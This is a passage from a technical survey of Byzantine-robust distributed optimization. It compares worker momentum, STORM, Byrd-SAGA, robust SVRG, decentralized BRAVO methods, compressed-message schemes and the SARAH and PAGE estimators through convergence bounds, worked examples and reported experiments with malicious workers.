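Here α is the weight on the newest gradient, and many papers write β for 1 − α. If the iterate stayed in place, the variance of m_i would settle at ασ²/(2 − α), which is σ²/19 for α = 0.1 and σ²/199 for α = 0.01. The bound on the aggregator's squared error falls by the same factor.

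Averaging over rounds reduces honest workers' noise but not a consistent shift. Suppose an attacker shifts its messages by 0.1 standard deviations of the honest noise, which is too small to detect in one round. With α = 0.01, averaging reduces the standard deviation of an honest worker's messages to 0.07 times its original value, so the same shift becomes 1.4 standard deviations.

The workers have to do the averaging before the server aggregates. If the server averages the aggregated directions instead, attackers have already biased each of them, and the lower bound still applies.

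### Lag

Momentum mixes in gradients from earlier iterates. The average age of the gradients in m_i is (1 − α)/α steps, or 9 steps for α = 0.1 and 99 steps for α = 0.01. Take the losses x² + 3x and x² − 3x, whose average x² has gradient 2x. The sampling noise is +3 or −3 everywhere. If x falls steadily by 0.01 per step, the errors in one worker's message are:

| α | Standard deviation of the noise | Lag |
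| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain SGD) | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.98 |

When all workers have the same data, their messages lag by the same amount. This lag points the step in an outdated direction, but it doesn't widen the spread of the honest workers' messages or give attackers more room.

For momentum SGD on one machine, Karimireddy and colleagues bound both errors together. Let e_t be the difference between the momentum vector and the current full gradient, and d_t the direction of the step. If α is at least 4Lγ, then

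E‖e_t‖² ≤ (1 − α/2) E‖e_{t−1}‖² + L²γ²(1 − α)(1 + 2/α) E‖d_{t−1}‖² + α²σ².

The last term is the new noise. The middle term is the lag, since the gradient can change by at most Lγ‖d_{t−1}‖ in one step. Because the old error shrinks by only α/2 per step, the two terms build up to about

2ασ² + 4(Lγ/α)²‖d‖².

A smaller α lowers the noise and raises the lag. The robust method sets α = 8Lγ, which keeps the lag part below ‖d‖²/16, small enough for the progress of the step to outweigh it. But α is then proportional to the step size γ, so the noise goes to zero only if the step size does. For a run of K rounds, α and γ are both proportional to 1/√K, and each worker in effect averages about √K past gradients, or about 100 for 10,000 rounds.

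With identical data across workers, the average squared gradient norm over K rounds is then of order

σ√((cδ + 1/n)/K),

leaving out faster-shrinking terms and taking L and the initial loss gap as constants. No floor remains. In the form that Gorbunov and colleagues use, reaching ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε takes on the order of

1/ε² + σ²(cδ + 1/n)/ε⁴

rounds. The part with 1/n shrinks as honest workers join. The part with cδ does not, so a fixed malicious share slows training by a factor that grows with the size of the system. When only about one worker is malicious, δ is 1/n and the attack changes the rate by only a constant factor.

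### Correcting the lag with STORM

Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, add a correction for the lag. Their method, STORM (stochastic recursive momentum), draws a fresh sample at each step and computes its gradient twice, at the current iterate x_t and at the previous one. Writing g for the gradient on that sample, the new estimate is

d_t = g(x_t) + (1 − α)(d_{t−1} − g(x_{t−1})).

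Plain momentum carries over (1 − α)d_{t−1} unchanged. STORM first adds g(x_t) − g(x_{t−1}), the change in the gradient measured on one sample, to d_{t−1}. This works like SVRG's control variate with the previous iterate as the reference point.

In the example above, both samples' gradients change by the same amount in each step, so the correction is exact and removes the lag, leaving only the noise of 0.21 at α = 0.01. In general, the samples' gradients change by different amounts, so the correction has an error, but its mean is zero. These errors partly cancel from step to step, while the lag of plain momentum builds up in one direction. If each step contributes an error of size s, the accumulated squared error is of order s²/α² for momentum and s²/α for STORM.

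STORM can therefore use a much smaller α, of order L²γ² instead of Lγ. Cutkosky and Orabona prove that its expected gradient norm falls as 1/K^(1/3), compared with 1/K^(1/4) for SGD. Their proof requires every sample's loss to be smooth, while the proof for SGD does not. Earlier variance-reduced methods with this rate needed at least one accurate reference gradient, often from a very large batch, but STORM can start from a single sample.

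Karimireddy and colleagues let each worker run this estimator and send the result to a robust aggregator. With identical data across workers, the number of rounds becomes

1/ε² + σ√(cδ + 1/n)/ε³.

The table shows both formulas for 100 workers, with σ, c and the omitted constants set to 1:

| Target ε | Momentum, no attackers | Momentum, 10% malicious | STORM, no attackers | STORM, 10% malicious |
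| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1,200 | 200 | 430 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁵ |
| 0.001 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁸ |

At high accuracy, attackers increase the number of rounds needed by a factor of 11 for momentum and about 3.3 for STORM, because STORM's round count depends on the square root of cδ + 1/n. Each STORM round takes two gradients per worker instead of one.

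### Tuning

The best step size and α for worker momentum depend on L, σ, δ and c. A server rarely knows the malicious share, and attackers have no reason to reveal it. Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, avoid most of this with a method that averages twice. Workers compute gradients at a weighted average of all past iterates, which moves less and less as training goes on, and they apply STORM's correction with α = 1/t at step t. For convex losses on a bounded set, the expected squared error of each honest message is at most a constant divided by t. The step size depends only on L and the number of rounds. (A separate 2026 method, also based on "double momentum", adds compressed messages.)

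A wide range of safe step sizes is useful in practice. According to Dahan and Levy, for plain momentum the largest step size that keeps the optimal rate is only a constant factor above the smallest, while for their method the ratio grows like √K. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method did better than momentum when nearly half of the workers were malicious. When only 4 of 17 workers were malicious and attacked by flipping labels, momentum converged faster. The double averaging makes the steps very small, which slows convergence with little benefit when the attack is weak.

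### Experiments with and without momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and 32 samples per gradient. Five workers were malicious in most tests, and 11 in the test with the attack of Xie and colleagues. Without momentum, every robust rule, including their own centred clipping, lost significant accuracy under the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every rule, most clearly against the Baruch and Xie attacks, and larger momentum made training more stable. Centred clipping with momentum performed very close to training without attackers.

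These runs changed the amount of noise in the messages but not its source. Ruan and colleagues varied sampling noise and data heterogeneity separately, using a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and four aggregation rules. None of the workers was malicious in these two comparisons:

| Samples per gradient | Workers' data | Robust SGD | Robust SGD with momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | very different | worse than plain averaging | about the same as without momentum |
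| 1 | similar | much worse than plain averaging | close to plain averaging |

Momentum helped with sampling noise but made almost no difference when the problem was heterogeneity. In experiments that combined single-sample gradients, very different data across workers and four malicious workers, momentum improved every aggregation rule under every attack, but it did not close the gap to plain averaging over the honest workers. The same happened with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

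### Error bounds from 2026

The theory of Ruan and colleagues matches that pattern. They assume that the average squared distance between honest workers' full gradients and their mean is at most

ζ² + B²‖∇f(x)‖²,

so workers may differ more when the gradient is large. Write R for the aggregator's guaranteed squared error as a multiple of the honest spread V, as in the earlier table of aggregation rules. For smooth non-convex losses, the floors on the average squared gradient norm are of order

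- R(σ² + ζ²)/(1 − RB²) for robust SGD, and
- Rζ²/(1 − RB²) with worker momentum.

If ‖∇f(x)‖² is at least 2μ times the loss gap everywhere, as it is for strongly convex losses, the same expressions divided by μ bound the loss gap. Momentum removes the σ² term, but the remaining terms still shrink at the same rates, like 1/√K in the non-convex case and like 1/K when the gradient condition holds.

The denominator restricts the choice of aggregator. For robust SGD, RB² has to stay below about 1. With 10% of workers malicious, B² can be up to about 1.2 with the trimmed mean but only about 0.2 with the geometric median.

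Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. They construct a problem and an aggregation rule whose error is always as large as R permits and always points in the same direction, so training settles at the wrong point. This means no analysis based on R alone can improve the upper bounds. A particular rule with the same R could still do better, because the lower bound uses a rule built to be as bad as possible. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues gives a smaller lower bound, which depends on δ instead of R, but it holds for every permutation-invariant algorithm.

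Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, relax the smoothness assumption instead. Ordinary L-smoothness fails for losses as simple as x⁴, whose curvature grows without limit, so they allow the smoothness constant to grow with the gradient, roughly as L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖. A fixed step size can then overshoot where the gradient is large, so the server divides the aggregated momentum vector by its length and every step has length γ. The smallest expected gradient norm over K rounds falls like 1/K^(1/4), the same rate as momentum SGD under ordinary smoothness, down to a floor that is proportional to ζ and again does not depend on σ. The weight α = 1/√(K + 1) does not depend on σ or δ either. In tests on MNIST, a synthetic problem and a small language model, the method withstood attacks better than momentum without normalisation.

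Malinovsky and colleagues extend this approach to Muon, an optimiser that many groups use for language models. For each weight matrix, Muon replaces the momentum with a matrix that has the same singular directions but all its singular values equal. Under the attacks they tried, it gave better results than SGD or normalised SGD on a 38-million-parameter language model and two image networks. Heterogeneity still keeps the guaranteed error bound from reaching zero.

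Both analyses measure the aggregator's error by distance instead of squared distance, which makes them pessimistic when attackers are rare. Suppose n − 1 workers send 0 and one sends 1. If the worker sending 1 is malicious, all honest messages are 0 and the rule has to return 0. If a worker sending 0 is malicious instead, the rule receives the same messages and still returns 0, but the honest mean is 1/(n − 1). The average distance between two honest messages is 2/(n − 1), so the error is half that distance for any n. With squared distances, the squared error is 1/(2(n − 1)) times the average squared distance between honest messages, a ratio that goes to zero as n grows.

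### Momentum compared with SAGA and SVRG

| Method | Gradients per step | Worker stores | Works on streaming data | Honest noise with a constant step size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker momentum | 1 | one average | yes | stays positive |
| STORM | 2 | one average and the last iterate | yes | stays positive |
| SAGA | 1 | up to m gradients and their mean | no | goes to zero |
| SVRG | 2, plus full passes | reference point and its full gradient | no | goes to zero |

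Momentum has practical advantages over SAGA and SVRG. It requires neither a gradient table nor a full pass over the data, and its bounds do not depend on m. It also works when samples arrive as a stream and each is seen only once, a setting in which SAGA and SVRG cannot run.

Momentum does not converge linearly to the exact solution. Reducing the variance among honest workers 100-fold requires an α about 100 times smaller, and the step size must shrink by the same factor because α is tied to it. SAGA and SVRG can reach the same variance with a constant step size, because their variance shrinks as they approach the solution.

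Gorbunov and colleagues showed this difference in an experiment on regularised logistic regression with four honest workers and one malicious one, all with access to the full dataset. Their variance-reduced method, which uses a recursive estimator, converged linearly both without an attack and under four attacks. SGD with worker momentum did not converge linearly in any of these tests.

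## SAGA and SVRG combined with robust aggregation

Wu and colleagues proposed Byrd-SAGA, in which the workers use SAGA and the server aggregates their messages with the geometric median. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), it was the first method to use variance reduction against Byzantine workers.

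### Byrd-SAGA step by step

At the start, each honest worker fills a gradient table for its own m samples and sends the table's mean to the server. The server takes a first step against the geometric median of these means. Every later round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current x to all workers.
2. Each honest worker draws one of its samples, sends its SAGA direction to the server and updates its table. Malicious workers send whatever they like.
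3. The server computes the geometric median of all n messages and takes a step of size γ against it.

### The two error floors

Wu and colleagues prove one theorem for Byrd-SAGA and another for robust SGD, in which the server takes the geometric median of plain stochastic gradients. Both theorems assume that f is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth, and the Byrd-SAGA proof also uses the smoothness of every sample's loss. The constant C = (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ) is the same as in the geometric-median bound.

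| | Robust SGD | Byrd-SAGA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest step γ | μ/(2L²) | μ/(4√5 Cm²L²) |
| Shrinkage of the error per step | γμ | γμ/2 |
| Floor on the squared distance to x⋆ | 4C²(σ² + ζ²)/μ² | 10C²ζ²/μ² |

The error floor of robust SGD depends on the sampling noise σ², but that of Byrd-SAGA does not. If all honest workers hold the same data, ζ² is zero and Byrd-SAGA converges to the exact solution, however noisy the individual gradients are.

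A smaller step size lowers the error floor of SGD on a single machine but not that of robust SGD, because attackers can push the geometric median in the same direction at every step. Reducing the gradient noise itself is therefore more valuable for robust SGD.

The bounds are too loose to predict the actual error. For μ = 0.01, a noise variance of 0.1 and 20 malicious workers out of 70, the guaranteed floor for robust SGD is a squared distance of about 44,000. Because of the constants in the bounds, Byrd-SAGA has a lower guaranteed floor than robust SGD only if the noise is large enough that σ² is more than 1.5 times ζ².

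### Logistic regression with 20 attackers

Wu and colleagues trained a regularised logistic regression with 50 honest workers and 20 malicious ones. They used two datasets, IJCNN1 with 49,990 samples and COVTYPE with 581,012, and divided each evenly among the honest workers. The malicious workers tried three attacks:

- In the Gaussian attack, they sent random vectors centred on the honest mean, with variance 30.
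- In the sign-flipping attack, they sent −3 times the honest mean.
- In the zero-gradient attack, they sent −2.5 times the honest mean, which makes the 70 messages sum to zero.

Plain averaging failed under every attack. With the geometric median, Byrd-SAGA reached the smallest loss gap on IJCNN1, followed by SGD with batches of 50 and then SGD with single samples. The variance of the honest messages followed the same order, at about 10⁻³ for SAGA, 10⁻² for mini-batch SGD and 10⁻¹ for single-sample SGD. On COVTYPE, SAGA and mini-batch SGD had variances of the same order of magnitude and reached similar loss gaps. SAGA converged faster because it could use twice the step size, and it computed one gradient per step instead of 50.

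In a second experiment, every honest worker held the full IJCNN1 dataset, so ζ² was zero while σ² was unchanged. Byrd-SAGA's error vanished, as its theorem predicts. The errors of single-sample and batch SGD stayed the same as in the first experiment even though the step sizes were 50 times smaller, which is consistent with an error floor that does not depend on the step size γ.

Wu and colleagues also ran SAGA workers with other aggregation rules. Krum did best under the sign-flipping and zero-gradient attacks. The geometric median did best under the Gaussian attack and performed well under the other two.

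None of the three attacks is designed to be hidden by the noise, unlike the attack of Baruch and colleagues. These experiments therefore test how well the aggregator withstands crude attacks, and provide less evidence about the subtle ones that motivate variance reduction.

### MNIST, where large batches often win

Wu and colleagues also trained a small neural network on MNIST, with one hidden layer of 50 units, for 15,000 steps. The theorems do not cover this case because the loss is not convex. These are the test accuracies with the geometric median:

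| Attack | SGD | SGD, batches of 50 | Byrd-SAGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Gaussian | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Sign-flipping | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Zero-gradient | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

With plain averaging, no method exceeded 36.3% under any attack. Large batches beat Byrd-SAGA in three of the four rows, including the one without attackers, but used far more computation. Each worker held 1,200 images, so 15,000 steps amount to 12.5 passes over those images for SAGA and 625 for batches of 50. The table has no comparison at equal computation, which would probably favour SAGA.

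The accuracy of 0.03% is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the model must have learned to avoid the right answer. This may be because the attackers reversed the direction of the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all messages. Suppose all 50 honest gradients have about the same length r, and 20 attackers all send the same vector, pointing against the honest mean. At zero, each message pulls the median toward itself with unit strength, whatever its length, so the attackers pull with a combined strength of 20. The honest messages point in many directions, and their combined pull is only 50 times the length of their mean divided by r. If the mean is shorter than 0.4r, the attackers' pull is stronger and the geometric median points the wrong way.

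With single samples, r consists mostly of noise and the mean is much shorter, so the server's updates increase the loss. Batches and SAGA corrections both reduce r without changing the expected mean. The Gaussian attack does little harm because the attackers pull in random directions, so their combined strength is about √20, or 4.5.

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Finite-Sum Optimization over Networks*, an earlier conference paper by Wu, Ling and colleagues, reports the same accuracies but attributes the third row to a different attack, in which malicious workers send 4 times the honest mean. The sign-flipping label is more plausible because plain averaging scored only between 0.11% and 0.16% in that row. Sending −3 times the mean reverses the plain average, which fits such low accuracy, whereas sending 4 times the mean would make the average 1.9 times as long without changing its direction.

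### The cost of the guarantee

Byrd-SAGA's theorem requires a very small step size, of order μ/(m²L²), so the number of steps is of order m²κ². The table compares the guarantees for m = 1,000 samples per worker, κ = 100 and no attackers, so that C = 2. It lists the steps needed to shrink the decaying part of the error by a factor of a million, and the time they would take at one millisecond each.

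| Method | Steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGA on one machine | 2.8 × 10⁴ | 28 seconds |
| Robust SGD, down to its floor | 2.8 × 10⁵ | 4.6 minutes |
| Byrd-SAGA | 4.9 × 10¹² | 157 years |

Gorbunov and colleagues criticise the theorem because the rate it gives falls far short of SAGA's known rate, even when no worker is malicious and all workers have the same data. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used far larger steps than the theorem permits. With about 1,000 samples per worker, μ = 0.01 and L = 1, the theorem would limit the step size to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, but they used 0.02 on IJCNN1.

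A theorem in the conference paper uses much larger steps, about 1/(69L) for the same m, κ and C. However, its floor contains σ² and a bound on the size of the gradients, and is always higher than the floor for robust SGD in the later paper. The tiny steps remove σ² from the floor.

### Why a biased aggregator needs small steps

SAGA's usual proof relies on unbiased directions, and the geometric median is biased. Let e be the difference between the aggregated direction and ∇f(x). The proof for Byrd-SAGA starts from

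E‖x_{k+1} − x⋆‖² ≤ (1 − γμ)‖x_k − x⋆‖² + (2γ/μ) E‖e‖².

In the proof for unbiased gradient estimates, the noise is multiplied by a small constant times γ². Here the squared error is multiplied by 2γ/μ, which equals 1,200γ² when γ = 1/(6L) and κ = 100.

The remaining hope is to make e small. With no data heterogeneity, the geometric-median bound gives E‖e‖² ≤ C²L²S, where S is the average squared distance between x and the points at which workers computed their stored gradients. An entry is on average m steps old. Each step moves the iterate by roughly γ‖∇f(x)‖, which is at most γL times the distance D to the minimum, so the entries are about mγLD away. The error can thus be as large as CL × mγLD. The gradient's pull towards the minimum is at least μD. For the pull to win,

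γ < μ/(CmL²).

A smaller step keeps the table fresher relative to the distance that remains, and this makes the bias small enough.

This rough argument gives a limit proportional to 1/m, while the theorem has 1/m² because of how Wu and colleagues bound S after a step. They split a squared sum into two parts using a weight of 1/m. The table update contributes a factor of 1 − 1/m per step, but the weight multiplies this by 1 + 1/m, which gives 1 − 1/m². With a weight of 1/(2m), the factor is at most 1 − 1/(2m). The rest of the proof then allows a step of μ/(15.5CmL²), and the number of steps falls from order m²κ² to order mκ². In the example above, the time falls from 157 years to about 100 days. The factor of m² is therefore an artefact of the proof, but the guaranteed rate is still much slower than SAGA's own.

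### An example where the noise never vanishes

The noise of SVRG shrinks when x and the reference point w both approach the minimum. Attackers can prevent that. Take the two losses from the earlier example,

f₁(x) = ½x² + 3x and f₂(x) = (3/2)x² − 3x,

with their minimum at 0, and suppose that many workers hold both samples. An SVRG worker that draws f₁ sends x + w, and one that draws f₂ sends 3x − w. The average is 2x, the exact gradient. About half of the honest workers send each value, so even a modest group of attackers can decide the median by always sending x + w. The server then moves x towards −w, which is as far from the minimum as w was. When the workers take the new x as their reference point, the attackers can send it back to the other side.

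The table follows one round from x = w = 1 with γ = 1/8.

| Steps since the last refresh | x with averaging, no attackers | x with the median, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.056 | −0.474 |
| 20 | 0.003 | −0.862 |
| 40 | 0.00001 | −0.990 |

The noise stays large under attack because the iterate x never settles near the reference point w. The gradient and the bias that attackers can introduce are both proportional to distances, so they shrink together. Convergence requires the bias to stay much smaller than the gradient at every distance, which variance reduction alone does not ensure.

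There are two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for workers to refresh their reference points every five steps, so that x stays within 0.40 of the minimum after a round, whichever message the attackers support. The second is to use larger batches. With a batch of b samples, the honest messages have a standard deviation of |x − w|/√b. If attackers can shift the result by one standard deviation, a batch of 4 moves the resting point from −w to −w/3, and a batch of 16 moves it to −w/7, so every round brings x closer to the minimum.

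### Loopless SVRG with a robust aggregator

Fedin and Gorbunov (2023) use large batches as the remedy in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*. They assume that all workers have access to the same m samples and that every sample's loss is convex and L-smooth. Each honest worker runs loopless SVRG with its own reference point, averages the correction over b samples, and refreshes the reference point with probability p, usually about b/m. The server applies an agnostic robust aggregator with constant c, such as a median combined with bucketing.

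One theorem allows any batch size and assumes that the sampling noise is at most σ². With γ up to 1/(12L), and at most p/μ, the method converges linearly to a floor of about

32cδσ²/(bμ²).

The floor disappears when there are no attackers, because δ is then zero. Otherwise it still contains σ², as it would if the workers ran plain SGD, because the proof bounds the noise of the fresh and stored gradients separately, without using the fact that the two noises cancel. The resulting bound on the squared spread between honest messages is 8σ²/b, four times as large as for plain SGD.

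Their other theorem does use the cancellation, and it drops the noise assumption. If γ is at most 1/(144L) and at most p/μ, and the batch satisfies

b ≥ cδ/(γμ),

the method converges linearly to the exact solution. The condition comes from the same mismatch as before. The aggregator's error enters the distance recursion with a weight proportional to γ/μ, and the proof can absorb only terms of order γ². Averaging over b samples divides the squared error by b, which closes the gap when b is at least of order cδ/(γμ).

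At the largest step, 1/(144L), the required batch is 144cδκ, or 1,440 for δ = 0.1, c = 1 and κ = 100. Smaller steps help Byrd-SAGA but increase the required batch here, because the proof does not track the distance between x and the reference points. Fedin and Gorbunov believe that increasing the batch is unavoidable in the worst case, because their analysis is very sensitive to bias in the update direction.

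A batch of 1,440 is useless if workers have only 1,000 samples each, because they could compute full gradients instead. Since their data are identical, all honest workers would then send the same gradient, and a robust aggregator would return it exactly. Robust SVRG should therefore be compared with full gradient descent on larger datasets too. At κ = 100, gradient descent takes about 1,400 passes over the data to reduce the error by a factor of a million. Robust SVRG is guaranteed to do this in about 1,700 passes with a million samples and 170 with ten million. It has an advantage only when the dataset is much larger than the required batch.

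### Comparison with Byrd-SAGA

Fedin and Gorbunov extend Byrd-SAGA's bound to batches and compare the number of rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- m²κ²/(b²(1 − 2δ)) for Byrd-SAGA
- κ + m/b for robust SVRG, when b is large enough

For a million samples, κ = 100, δ = 0.1 and b = 1,440, these are about 6 × 10⁹ and 800. The comparison is uneven because Byrd-SAGA's theorem also covers workers with different data and allows a batch size of one.

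Their experiments used regularised logistic regression on four datasets of 8,124 to 49,749 samples, with three malicious workers out of 16. They included the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues, which are subtler than those in the Byrd-SAGA tests. With γ = 1/(12L) and batches of 1% of the data, robust SVRG reached very high accuracy in every run. Even with single samples, the loss gap always fell to 10⁻⁵ or lower. The theorem would require much larger batches. They set the regularisation to L/1,000, so κ is about 1,000 and, if c = 1, the batch would have to be 27,000 samples, more than the whole dataset in two of the four cases.

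With the same step size and batches of 1%, robust SVRG was more accurate than Byrd-SAGA in all cases, and smaller steps did not improve Byrd-SAGA's accuracy. Robust SVRG performed about as well as Byz-VR-MARINA, the recursive-estimator method of Gorbunov and colleagues. These runs do not show that SVRG corrections are better than SAGA's, because robust SVRG and Byrd-SAGA also differ in how the server aggregates.

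### An SVRG method that corrects at the server

Khanduri, Bulusu and colleagues (2019) proposed an SVRG-like method in *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations*, although Fedin and Gorbunov write that no Byzantine-robust version of SVRG existed before theirs. The earlier method works quite differently. Its workers compute only the reference gradient, each on a batch of B samples. The server filters these gradients, averages those that remain, and runs the whole inner loop itself on its own samples.

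The filter looks for a message that has more than half of all messages within a certain radius, and keeps every message within twice that radius of it. The radius is proportional to 1/√B, so larger batches make the filter stricter. The filter can be this simple because Khanduri and colleagues assume that every stochastic gradient is within a known distance V of the true gradient.

Attackers never touch the individual corrections here, and can distort only the reference gradient. The bound on the average squared gradient norm contains a term of order δ²V²/B for their influence, up to a logarithm. It has δ² instead of δ because the noise is bounded. To reach ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, the server and each worker need about

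(1/n^(2/3) + δ^(4/3))/ε^(10/3)

gradients, leaving out logarithms. With 100 workers, the two terms are equal at ten attackers, and beyond that the attack dominates.

The server needs its own samples from the same distribution as the workers' data. This is reasonable in a datacentre but defeats the purpose of federated learning.

### Networks without a server

Some systems have no server that all participants trust. Each agent then keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours in a network. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, give two methods for this setting, BRAVO-SAGA and BRAVO-LSVRG. Agent i receives models x_l from its neighbours and updates its own by

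x_i ← x_i − γ(v_i + ν Σ_l sign(x_i − x_l)).

Here v_i is the agent's SAGA or loopless SVRG direction, computed on its own data, ν is a penalty weight, and the sign applies to each coordinate separately. The second term pulls the agent towards its neighbours, but each neighbour contributes only +ν or −ν per coordinate, so a malicious neighbour that sends enormous entries has no more influence than one that sends a slightly different model.

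The design avoids much of the conflict between unbiased corrections and biased aggregation because no gradient passes through an aggregator. The direction v_i stays unbiased, and bias enters only through the signs, which have a fixed size. The proof therefore allows step sizes of order μ/(mL²), without the m² in Byrd-SAGA's theorem.

The floor comes from the signs. Let d be the number of parameters and B_i the number of malicious neighbours of agent i. The floor contains a term proportional to

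ν²d Σ_i B_i²,

summed over honest agents. A smaller step does not reduce this term, and Peng and colleagues prove that no method of this type can avoid it. The floor also contains terms that shrink with the step size, and one of them depends on the number of honest neighbours, so the error is not zero even when nobody attacks. The penalty has to be strong enough to make the honest agents agree, which requires a larger ν when their data differ more. The theorem also requires that the honest agents remain connected to one another after removing all malicious agents.

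Variance reduction matters less here than in Byrd-SAGA. The same method with plain stochastic gradients, called DRSA, has an additional error floor of order γσ²/μ, which a smaller step size can reduce, as it can on a single machine. SAGA and SVRG remove this floor without shrinking the step size.

In the experiments, 100 agents trained a linear classifier on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Each pair of agents was connected with probability one half, and 20 agents were malicious. When the agents had similar data, all the robust methods did well under Gaussian and sign-flipping attacks. BRAVO was faster and more accurate than the others, mainly on Fashion-MNIST, where the gradients were noisier.

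When each group of ten agents held data from a single class, the attackers copied one honest agent. Only the attackers held data from two of the ten classes, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. BRAVO and DRSA both came close to this limit, while two methods based on trimmed means failed. The advantage of variance reduction appeared only in the distance to the solution, where BRAVO converged faster than DRSA with shrinking steps and had a smaller error than DRSA with a constant step.

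Peng and colleagues set ν to 0.005 under Gaussian attacks, 0.0001 under sign-flipping and 0.02 under copying. With copying, values ten times larger or smaller gave worse results. A defender would not know the attack in advance, so their results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Compressed messages

In federated learning, sending gradients often takes longer than computing them, so workers compress their messages. Take a compressor Q that is correct on average and satisfies

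E‖Q(v) − v‖² ≤ ω‖v‖².

If a worker keeps a random tenth of the coordinates and multiplies them by ten, ω is 9.

Zhu and Ling (2021) show in *BROADCAST* that compression does much more harm when the server uses a robust aggregator. With plain averaging and no attackers, compression forces SGD to take smaller steps but does not raise its error floor. With the geometric median, the floor gains a term proportional to C²ωG²/μ², where G² bounds the mean squared length of the stochastic gradients. The cause is again bias, since errors that would cancel in an average can add up in the geometric median.

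SAGA corrections do not remove the compression error, which is proportional to the message's length. They make worker i's message v_i settle at its full gradient, which is usually not zero at the solution when workers have different data. BROADCAST therefore compresses differences. Each worker i and the server keep identical copies of a vector h_i. The worker sends Q(v_i − h_i), the server reconstructs the message as h_i + Q(v_i − h_i), and both then add βQ(v_i − h_i) to h_i. As v_i settles, h_i approaches it, so the difference and the compression error both shrink to zero. The vector h_i has the same role as SAGA's stored gradients.

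The resulting floor is of order (1 + 6ω)C²ζ²/μ², which contains neither σ² nor G². However, the theorem keeps Byrd-SAGA's factor of m² in the step size, and it also requires

ωC² ≤ μ²/(56L²).

For κ = 100 and no attackers, ω can be at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Under that limit, a model must have more than 2.2 million parameters before a worker can drop even one random coordinate. Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that the theory covers almost no compression.

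The experiments used far stronger compression than that. With 50 honest and 20 malicious workers on COVTYPE and a mushroom dataset, honest workers sent only a tenth of the coordinates. Compressing the SAGA messages directly led to large errors under the sign-flipping and zero-gradient attacks. BROADCAST did slightly better than uncompressed Byrd-SAGA, which Zhu and Ling attribute to the rule that attackers also had to compress their messages. On MNIST with 180 honest and 20 malicious workers, BROADCAST was more accurate than the other compressed methods they tested. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.001 barely changed the final error.

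BROADCAST still needs a gradient table on every worker, and the server must also store a vector for each worker. The variance-reduced method in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* avoids the table by using the STORM estimator on each worker.

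## Recursive gradient estimators and their tighter guarantees

The proofs for Byrd-SAGA and robust SVRG track the distance to the minimum, and there a biased aggregator weakens the guarantee far more than noise of the same size. Recursive estimators allow a different proof, in which the effect of the bias is proportional to the length of the last step.

### SARAH

SVRG measures how much a sample's gradient has changed since a reference point, which may be many steps old. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *SARAH*, measure the change since the previous iterate instead. Their method starts from a full gradient v_0 = ∇f(x_0). At every later step it draws a sample j and sets

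v_k = v_{k−1} + ∇f_j(x_k) − ∇f_j(x_{k−1}).

Like SVRG, the recursive estimator computes two sample gradients per step and needs no gradient table. STORM uses the same update with a small extra weight on the newest gradient.

The estimate is biased. Averaging over the random draw j gives

E[v_k] = ∇f(x_k) + (v_{k−1} − ∇f(x_{k−1})),

so v_k inherits the whole error of v_{k−1}. New draws add errors of their own but do not correct the old ones.

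In return, each new error has mean zero and is at most proportional to the length of one step, so the expected squares add up. After s steps of length d in the same direction, the bound on the expected squared error is sL²d², whereas SVRG's bound, L²‖x − w‖², is s²L²d².

For the two losses from before, ½x² + 3x and (3/2)x² − 3x, with a start at 1 and γ = 1/8, the first step uses the exact gradient and reaches 0.75, where the true gradient is 1.5. SARAH and SVRG then have the same next direction, either 1.75 or 1.25 depending on which loss is drawn. After the following step, SARAH's expected squared error is 0.110 or 0.087, respectively, about half of SVRG's 0.220 or 0.165 with the same reference point.

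Without another full gradient, however, this advantage does not bring the iterate closer to the minimum. Each draw in the example multiplies v by 7/8 or 5/8, so the steps shrink to zero and the run stops at a random point. That point has mean 0, which is the minimum, and standard deviation 0.19. SVRG with the same reference point keeps moving around the minimum with the same standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues prove that SARAH's steps shrink linearly on strongly convex problems and regard this as a sign of stability. But the steps can vanish while the gradient does not, so SARAH still has to compute full gradients from time to time.

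### PAGE and the spare term in the descent inequality

*PAGE* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2020) replaces SARAH's two loops with a random choice at each step. With probability p, the method computes the full gradient at the new iterate. Otherwise, it adds the average gradient change over b random samples to the previous estimate. *A Short Note of PAGE* (Li, 2021) gives a one-page convergence proof that combines two inequalities and does not assume convexity.

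The first follows the error of the estimate:

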